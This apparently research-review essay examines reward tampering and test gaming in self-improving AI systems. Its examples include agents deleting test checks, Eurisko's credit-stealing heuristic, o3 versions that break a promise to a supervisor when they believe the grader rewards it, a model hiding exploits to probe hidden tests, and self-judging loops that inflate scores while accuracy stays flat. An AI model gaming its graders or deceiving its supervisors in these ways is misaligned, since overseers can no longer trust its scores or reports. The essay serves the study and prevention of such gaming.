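The Breakout loop has the hedonistic form whenever its gate relies on the agent's own new tests. It scores the candidate policy with the candidate's test, $V_{T'}(\pi')$, as the hedonistic agent scores the future with its future utility function. Scoring the candidate policy with the incumbent's test, $V_T(\pi')$, would be closer to the realistic form. The hedonistic form comes from the loop's acceptance rule, so it holds even if the language model that writes the files does not pursue high scores.

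### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) provides the standard model for cheating of the photograph kind. The model places a device called the delusion box between the agent and the world. At every step, the agent may send the box a program, which the box uses to transform whatever the world sends before it reaches the agent. The default program changes nothing. The box represents any shortcut by which an agent could control its own inputs.

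Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents, which have unlimited computing power and differ only in what they value:

- A *reinforcement-learning agent* values the reward signal in its input. It programs the box to send the maximum reward at every step.
- A *goal-seeking agent* gets its utility once its observations show that it has reached a goal. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that would count.
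- A *prediction-seeking agent* values correct predictions of its next input. It has the box send something easy to predict.
- A *knowledge-seeking agent* values observations that rule out ways the world might be. It doesn't make consistent use of the box, because an input that it wrote itself can tell it little about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be its probability that it does, and let $\bar r$, between 0 and 1, be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box pays 1 if the box is real and, at worst, nothing if it isn't. Not using it pays $\bar r$ if the box is real and at most 1 if it isn't. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

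$$p > p\bar r + (1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 and about 91% if it earns 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well needs to be more confident before corrupting its measure.

Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to change the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can lose that reward only if its code is changed. In a simplified case, they show that the best such agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole purpose is to preserve its own code. They also note that a Gödel machine would not protect against the delusion box.

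They present these results as statements with supporting arguments because they couldn't prove everything rigorously. For the knowledge-seeking agent, the argument covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Avoiding the box this way seems to give up a lot, because an agent that values new information has no particular reason to make parts or play Breakout. Anyone who wanted those things done would still need an agent to do them.

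### Judging plans by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyze both kinds of cheating in one framework. *Reward function tampering* changes the program that computes the reward, and *input tampering* changes the information that reaches that program. They ask when tampering would be an *instrumental goal* for an agent, meaning that the agent can tamper and would increase its reward by doing so.

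One way to answer this question is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward the agent maximises, the agent cannot gain by changing the function. If there is such a chain, the agent might gain, but not necessarily.

Their remedy for function tampering builds on Schmidhuber's idea and has the agent evaluate every future state by the reward function it has now. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that step. At step $k$, a standard agent plans to maximise the first of these sums, and an agent that uses *current-reward-function optimisation* plans to maximise the second:

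$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent can influence $\Theta_t$ for later steps, but $\Theta_k$ is already settled when it acts.

This leaves open how the agent expects its later self to behave if its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues show why that matters with a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

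| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Standard: expects to be rewarded by whatever function is in force later | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, taking into account that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, planning as if a change would not affect its later actions | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
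| Direct learner: treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that ends up hoarding rocks has the same outlook as the realistic agent of 2016, and it defends a mistaken goal for the same reason that the chess player defends a good one. The agent that lets the user correct it closely resembles the ignorant agent. Its indifference helps if somebody needs to repair its goal, but is dangerous if it might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues (2019) therefore leave the choice between these agents to the designer, who has to decide whether accidents or blocked corrections are the greater worry.

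None of this deals with false inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera, and the reward function counts them. A suggested solution, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that sticks pictures on its camera knows they are pictures, so it doesn't believe there are more diamonds and gets no extra reward. This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, and if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The second condition is hard to meet when the agent is a neural network.

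The direct learner gives the strongest reason to expect a rational agent to leave its measure alone. Its goal is whatever the user wants, and it treats the measure as evidence about that, so corrupting the measure would only make it less informed. Everitt and colleagues show that, under the assumptions of their framework, its only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make them more informative. Even that incentive can lead to harm, and they mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. The designer must also give the direct learner a correct account of how the user's data relate to the user's wishes.

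These results assume that the reward function is *private*, which Everitt and colleagues define as affecting the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fits self-improving systems badly. In a gated Breakout loop, the self-score also determines which version survives. An agent that cared only about good play might then have a reason to inflate the score, if it was convinced that its new paddle rules were better and expected an honest test to reject them. If its confidence was misplaced, the loop could no longer detect the mistake.

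Everitt and colleagues don't claim to have solved the harder problem of writing a good reward function. An agent that never tampers will still exploit a bad one, as the rock collector does.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

All of these results assume an agent that maximises a stated function, and training a neural network doesn't obviously produce one. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it generally won't, and that people who expect trained agents to seek reward have mistaken the tool that shapes an agent for the goal the agent ends up with. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task (eating pizza, in his example) over doing the task without getting reward.

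The equation for REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, makes his point easier to see. When the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$, training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$, and $R$ determines how far to move in that direction. Nothing here requires the network to represent reward, let alone to want it. A network that earned its rewards by making parts may end up with habits that produce parts, or with a tendency to seek out parts, or with some other disposition that happened to pay.

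On this view, an agent that has never rewritten the meter for 100 is not drawn to do so, because training strengthens only what the agent has done. But if the agent rewrites the meter once by accident during training, the resulting step is ten times as large as the step for an honest 10, other things being equal. Turner's argument therefore holds only if tampering was absent or unprofitable during training, and only for some training methods. In a note added in September 2023, he restricted the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used relative. These adjust behaviour directly, without a built-in planner. If engineers build an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction, reward is its target by construction.

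Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach the opposite conclusion about a different kind of agent. This agent is advanced, plans ahead in an unfamiliar environment and must learn its goal from the rewards it receives. Its designers send a large reward to signal that something in the world has pleased them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what pleased them, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute this.

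In the parts example, a little doubt about its goal is enough to make the agent tamper with the meter. As long as the meter works, the hypotheses "my goal is parts" and "my goal is a high reading" fit the data equally well. Suppose the agent gives the second a probability of $q$. Honest work earns 10 under either hypothesis, while rewriting the meter earns 100 under the second and nothing under the first, so its expected value is $100q$. The agent therefore rewrites the meter if $q$ exceeds 10%. If it tries the rewrite as an experiment, it receives the 100 predicted by the second hypothesis instead of the 0 predicted by the first, and becomes more confident that its goal was a high reading all along.

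This argument also depends on its premises. The agent must treat reward as evidence about its goal and plan accordingly, and it must not start out so biased towards the intended goal that $q$ stays negligible. It must also be able to reach the mechanism that provides the reward and overcome anyone who tries to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, lists among the assumptions that the agent has a sufficiently rich set of actions and that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible. An agent with write access to its own tests can already reach the mechanism, and in an unprotected loop nobody is trying to stop it.

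The main disagreement is over the first premise. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that reasons about what its rewards mean, whereas Turner doubts that ordinary policy-gradient training produces an agent that cares about reward. Both arguments can be sound because they concern different agents. Which one applies to a particular network is an empirical question that researchers are not yet well equipped to answer. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) quotes Stuart Russell's 2020 remark that the field was only beginning to analyse what even simple decision-making systems pursue, and doubts that the field understands this much better now.

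Neither argument fully applies to the Breakout agent. Its weights stay fixed, so the self-score never enters an update like the one above. The language model receives the self-score as text, which it can take into account or ignore. The model also doesn't have to infer its goal from scores alone, because it can read instructions, and an instruction to play well is evidence against the hypothesis that only the number matters.

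*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes the process by which feedback shapes an agent from the process by which the agent chooses actions. Both processes run at once in a system that keeps learning, but only the second continues in a system that stops training before it is used. A gated self-improvement loop is a system that keeps learning, because the gate keeps selecting edits even though the model doesn't change. Even if Turner is entirely right about the model, the loop as a whole would still select for high scores.

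Turner's definition suggests an experiment in which a system must choose between completing the task and getting a high score. A system that reliably chose the score would count as a reward optimiser, but the definition doesn't require it to represent reward or search for ways of getting it. Systems can also game a measure without reasoning about it, so the choice alone wouldn't show that a system did so on purpose.

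## What separates explicit gaming from implicit gaming?

Suppose two Breakout agents delete the same check from tests.py. The check tests their paddle rules with unreliable controls. Agent A knows that its rules fail the check and wants a higher pass rate. Agent B wrongly believes that the controls always work in the real game, so it thinks it is removing a mistake. Both agents' self-scores rise, but they still miss the same balls.

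Agent A's edit is *explicit gaming*, which means that a system distinguishes the score from the goal and acts to raise the score at the goal's expense. Agent B's edit is *implicit gaming*, which means that selection, easy tests or shared errors raise the score without matching progress toward the goal, though no step was aimed at that result.

The edited files look identical, so only the systems' responses to new information would tell A and B apart. If A learned that the check no longer counted towards its score, it would have no reason to delete it, whereas B would delete it anyway. If both learned the truth about the controls, B would put the check back and A wouldn't. Explicit gaming requires a system whose actions depend on what it believes about the scoring, separately from what it believes about the task, but the system doesn't have to feel guilty.

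### Intent, disclosure and tampering

Three questions about reward hacking can have different answers in the same case, though people who write about it often conflate them: whether the system aimed at the score, whether its reasoning mentions that aim, and whether it altered the test.

Disclosure causes the most confusion, because some researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" to describe it. Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call reward hacking explicit when it is visible in that text and implicit when the text looks innocent. A model that cheats on purpose without saying so is hacking implicitly in their usage but gaming explicitly under the definitions above. *Stated* and *unstated* are less ambiguous terms for their distinction.

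A model can also game a score openly and on purpose without tampering with the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A user asked one of them for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

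In the reverse case, a model alters the test without aiming at anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model could do this from a narrow habit that was rewarded in training, without reasoning about reward.

A model's talk about grading also doesn't prove that it intends to game the grader. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario it has been given. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may do a lot of this reasoning and then ignore what the grader rewards.

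| Case | Aimed at the score? | Stated in the reasoning? | Test or record altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A deletes a check and writes that this will raise its pass rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B deletes the same check and writes that the controls are reliable | No | It states the edit, but has no gaming to state | Yes |
| An o3 version answers 4 when the user wants an odd number | Yes | Yes | No |
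| A coding model skips hard tests out of habit | No | No | Yes |
| A model obtains the answers and keeps quiet about it | Yes | No | No |

Agent B is a problem for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning, because its explanation is complete and honest and the test still gets worse.

### Eurisko's credit-taking rule

One of the oldest examples of tampering in a self-improving program involves no evident intent. It comes from Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed from 1976 onwards to discover new concepts and *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. Its heuristics could examine and rewrite other heuristics. Each had a Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that recorded how useful it had been. When Eurisko chose which heuristics to run, it gave priority to those with higher Worth, other things being equal.

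H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote for itself, soon had almost the highest Worth possible. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that he and his colleagues were excited but couldn't at first see what made it so good. They watched it closely and found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture.

H59 falsified the record of results, which is tampering. But Lenat lists it among the program's strange bugs, and his description gives no reason to think that Eurisko had any notion of deserved credit or that H59 was a plan to exploit the credit system. The tampering required only that rules earned Worth by appearing on a list and could write to that list.

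The problem was harder to fix than to diagnose because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard that Lenat added there. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. This is the only first-hand account of H59, but it describes the same problem that the Breakout agent's write access creates.

Eurisko also exploited a test that it could not alter. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament for a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit cut the number of people aboard a ship to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Its fleet won. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko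 won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

Whether this was gaming depends on the goal. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and by that standard Eurisko did well. But he wrote that most of what Eurisko found concerned loopholes in the rules and had little to do with real naval design. If his goal had been to learn about naval design, the victories would have been a clear case of a high score without the knowledge it was meant to measure. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit, since he went through the program's output every morning and removed the heuristics he thought were wrong.

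### How scores rise without a cheat

Random edits to a test can inflate a score if the loop keeps the lenient ones, as in the leniency example. The same can happen among people who are all trying to do good work. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a hundred laboratories that compete on the number of papers they publish, and assumed that no laboratory ever cheats.

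Each laboratory has a *power*, $W$, which is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis it tests is true. It also has a level of *effort*, $e$, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives. Careful work is slower, so the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given step is

$$h(e) = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$$

and its rate of false positives is

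$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Leaving replications aside, a laboratory's expected number of papers per step is therefore

$$h(e)\,\big[0.1\,W + 0.9\,\alpha\big]$$

The laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. Putting that and two lower levels of effort into the formulas gives the following:

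| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A laboratory that takes the least possible care publishes almost nine times as much as one whose level of care starts at 75. It makes slightly more true discoveries, 8 per hundred steps instead of 5, because it runs more studies. But it also publishes 60 false ones instead of about 3, and its readers can't tell them from the true ones.

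At each step, the simulation closes the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories. It then picks ten at random again, and the one that has gained most from its publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort vary, effort fell and the share of false discoveries rose. Selection lowered effort without any laboratory deciding to be careless, because the careful ones had fewer successors.

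Replication between laboratories slowed this decline but did not stop it. In some runs, a quarter or half of all studies were replications, and a laboratory lost a hundred times what it had gained from a finding if that finding failed to replicate. Effort still eventually fell to its minimum, because some careless laboratories avoided being caught, and those did best. In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath reported a coding error in a different set of runs, in which laboratories could change how often they replicated, but maintained that their conclusions stand.

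The simulation shows that gaming can happen without intent, but not that unintentional gaming explains bad science. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated complaints. That fits their account, but it also fits scientists knowingly running small studies because they are an easy way to get papers. Smaldino and McElreath expect both explanations to be partly true and say that the evidence can't determine how much each contributes.

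Implicit gaming requires variation between candidates, a score that decides which ones continue, and inheritance of whatever worked. A gated self-improvement loop has all three by design. Agents that write their own tests can therefore drift towards high scores in much the same way as the laboratories, without any agent deliberately cheating.

### Measuring effort when the reasoning looks innocent

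If a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it, its written reasoning may be useless as evidence. Wang and colleagues look for unstated shortcuts by measuring how much of the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. A model that has to work out a difficult answer usually can't give it until near the end of its reasoning, but it can answer almost immediately if it found the answer elsewhere, however much plausible working it writes afterwards.

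TRACE cuts the chain of thought off at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. If a response earns nothing until 90% of the reasoning is in place and full reward after that, its score is 0.1. If the reward jumps at 10% instead, the score is 0.9.

Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in tasks and trained small Qwen models on them. In one version of the maths task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as correct, and some models learned to write ordinary-looking working and then put a minus sign in front of the result. For programming, one checker accepted any program that contained the word "else".

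Because they had built the loopholes, they could also check which answers depended on them. They replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, or ran the response through a checker without the loophole, and labelled an answer a hack if it then failed. TRACE's results matched these labels much better than those of another language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They measured the match by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. In one comparison on the leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for the other model. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the other model less than 0.1.

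Another of their experiments suggests that disclosure is a poor guide to intent because whether a model mentions a shortcut may depend largely on how much working the shortcut requires. When they disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12, the model took longer to learn the shortcut but was easier to catch because it wrote the calculation down.

TRACE sets its detection threshold by the model's behaviour before training, so a model that already cheated at that stage would raise the threshold, making its cheating harder to detect. A model that writes far more than it needs on every problem can look as if it is cheating. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalised high TRACE scores in training, models would learn to cheat in ways that only show once the reasoning is complete.

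TRACE mainly measures whether a shortcut was easy. The model that adds a minus sign may have worked out that the checker is faulty, or it may have learned a habit that was rewarded, and its score could be the same either way. TRACE might not flag Agent B at all, because Agent B could reason carefully from start to finish about controls it had misunderstood.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

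Agents A and B differed in how each would respond to new information about the scoring. Højmark and colleagues test for this difference by teaching two copies of a model opposite things about what the grader rewards, then giving both the same task. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour follows the beliefs it was taught. If a model skips tests purely from habit, both copies should behave the same way.

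Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because models can recognise the set-up as a test. In trials by Højmark and colleagues, one model sided with the user over the grader and explained that graders would reward this. The researchers instead train each copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that present a belief about what the grader rewards as established fact. The documents don't describe how a model responds, so that the model can't simply imitate the behaviour.

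A single belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes one style of code and then uses it, it may have inferred that users like it too. The documents therefore always set the grader against someone else. Write $R$ for the rate at which the model shows some feature $f$ of behaviour, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the opposing party. The measure is

$$R(G \text{ wants } f,\; D \text{ wants not-}f)\;-\;R(G \text{ wants not-}f,\; D \text{ wants } f)$$

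A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In one use of this method, Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish its coding task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

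| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. In one transcript, it recalled that the company's leadership would see a broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader would run the unit tests, and then made the promise while planning to break it. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

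The average gap in the grader's favour also grew over the training run on matters of pure style, such as single or double quotation marks. Gaps between other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later versions had only become better at absorbing documents. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on some coding tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to have particular loyalties. It identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to the model itself, which had learned its role least well. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Averaged over the different opponents, the gap on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86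 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

This is the best available evidence that some gaming is explicit, because a habit wouldn't reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader reversed. But the invented documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early version broke far fewer promises than that version had before reading them. The experiment also measures a model's tendency, so it can't show whether a particular edit to a file was deliberate. And the models tested were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that the public used.

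The experiments also show that models don't always state their intent. In tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions directed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came with no stated reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

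Some actions suggest intent on their own. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a hidden test suite. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In the survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026), Rogero concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and may cheat more severely when they are stuck. But a high cheating rate doesn't show whether a model cheats out of habit, on purpose, or both.

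### What to do about each kind

The model's intent hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether to believe a score. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, holds that an evaluation's result is no longer a valid measurement when a solution violates what the evaluator intended, whatever the model intended. Agents A and B both made the pass rate useless. But intent does matter to someone who has to prevent the gaming from happening again.

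Locking the test file stops both agents from deleting the check. Protecting the code was also the right fix for H59, which had no intentions to correct. But a lock only prevents tampering, so it would have done nothing about the 101 people on Eurisko's ships or the o3 version that answered 4.

When a system has learned the wrong lesson by accident, developers usually fix it by testing it in a wider range of situations. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, and further training can then correct it. This doesn't work on a reward-seeking model, because it works out what the grader will reward in each new situation and does that. During training it may behave exactly like a model with the goals its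 developers intended.

Punishment can also fail against both kinds of gaming, for different reasons. A reward-seeking model may respond to a penalty by learning what graders penalise, without becoming any less interested in graders. In the simulated laboratories, even a penalty of a hundred times the original gain didn't work, because the laboratories weren't choosing to be dishonest and too few of their false findings were discovered. A better remedy there is to change what earns a reward. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), a follow-up to that simulation, considers the publication of negative results and notes that some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before the results are known. A laboratory then gains much less from false positives.

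Explicit gaming can do less damage to a model's wider behavior when the model is told that the gaming is allowed. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic finding that models that learned to reward-hack in training also behaved worse on prompts unlike those they had trained on. They interpret this as a result of the models treating the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. The bad behavior spread less with *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. The model still uses the exploit and earns the same reward, but doing so no longer goes against its developers' apparent wishes. The technique is a partial remedy, and later work found that it can still have undesirable side effects.

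The line between explicit and implicit gaming is blurry. Reward-seeking comes in degrees, and nobody has established how large the gap between two copies must be before a model counts as gaming explicitly. It also varies by situation, so a model might attend to graders when it writes code and to the user when it chats. Finally, a gated loop selects for high scores even when every edit is honest, so it is hard to say that nothing in the system aims at them.

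Explicit gaming can also become implicit over time. Smaldino and McElreath note that a cheat may invent a way to inflate a measure, which then spreads because those who copy it succeed. The same could happen within a single Breakout run. Suppose agent A deletes the check in round three and leaves no note explaining why. In round nine, the model reads tests.py afresh, finds no sign that unreliable controls were ever an issue, and improves its paddle rules in good faith against the tests it has. The self-score is still too high, but the model is no longer trying to inflate it.

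## What happens when a language model is trained on its own judgments?

*Self-rewarding training* changes the weights of a language model, whereas the Breakout agent rewrites files and leaves its model's weights fixed. The model answers questions and grades its own answers, and training then makes it more likely to produce the answers it graded highly. The adjusted model answers the next batch of questions and grades those answers too.

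### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each round after that had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new questions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each question.
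3. The same model grades each answer out of 5 against a written list of criteria, with no reference answer to consult. It does this three times and the grades are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair, and training makes the model more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

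$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the round, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that copy. The grades only determine which answer is $y^+$. If the model has graded a wrong answer above a right one, the same formula makes the wrong answer more likely.

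Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers also rose, from 78.7% before the two rounds to 81.7% afterwards. This improvement in grading is what makes the idea attractive, because a better judge can produce better training data for the next round.

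The average answer also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to give longer answers higher grades, so some of the gain may be due to length. However, the researchers also preferred the later versions when they compared answers to fifty questions without knowing which model had written which. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether reward hacking could occur in the loop.

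Two later methods tried to improve the judge but still relied on the model's own judgments. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading, because a judge that stops improving gives less and less useful feedback and the model starts to exploit it. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics.

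### More accepted, no more correct

Mathematics is a good place to test that opinion because many problems have a single known answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran the loop on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. Zhou also compared the final answers with the known solutions, which neither the model nor the judge saw.

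The self-score here is the share of answers the model accepts as correct, and accuracy is the share that match the solutions. Zhou measured both on 1,319 separate test questions, averaging three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. The self-score rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In longer runs of five rounds, the self-score stayed near 0.9 and accuracy hardly changed.

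To test whether the training method itself inflated the judge's acceptance rate, Zhou repeated the training but preferred answers that matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the acceptance rate showed no clear change. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, acceptance had risen by 0.14 in the same comparison and accuracy had stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts. But accuracy rose only slightly even with perfect grading, so this method could teach the model very little, and flat accuracy alone isn't strong evidence against self-judging.

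Wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so the model had not simply learned to write more. They were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. On the available evidence, this is implicit gaming, because training reinforced whichever mistakes the judge had missed, without the model needing a plan. It doesn't happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

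### Judges from other families

A natural remedy is to use a different judge. Zhou gave the trained model's answers to models from other developers and to larger Qwen models, none of which was used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each of these models accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
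| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, though the effect was much smaller for the Llama model. The panel's 55% comes from its best run, and its average over three runs was 65%.

If the three judges made their mistakes independently, the panel would accept $0.906 \times 0.568 \times 0.918$, or 47%, of the wrong answers. The Llama model alone accepts 57%, and in practice adding the other two judges blocks fewer than two more of every hundred wrong answers. Zhou suggests that this happens because all three respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge's chance of accepting rises with plausibility, the three tend to fail on the same answers, and the panel accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent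 judges would.

Using the three-judge panel as the training reward left accuracy unchanged but raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that played no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### Where the gap comes from

Zhou derives the score gap from accuracy and the judge's two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so the self-score is

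$$V = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the score gap:

$$V - a = (1-a)f - am$$

The gap grows with each wrong answer that passes and shrinks with each right answer that fails. It is largest when the judge accepts everything ($f = 1$ and $m = 0$), and then it equals $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong.

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036. The formula gives $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$, which equals the measured gap between 0.716 and 0.209. After training, $f$ was 0.906 in the same run, and the formula gives a gap of about 0.72. The measured gap averaged 0.735 over three runs, out of a maximum of about 0.8.

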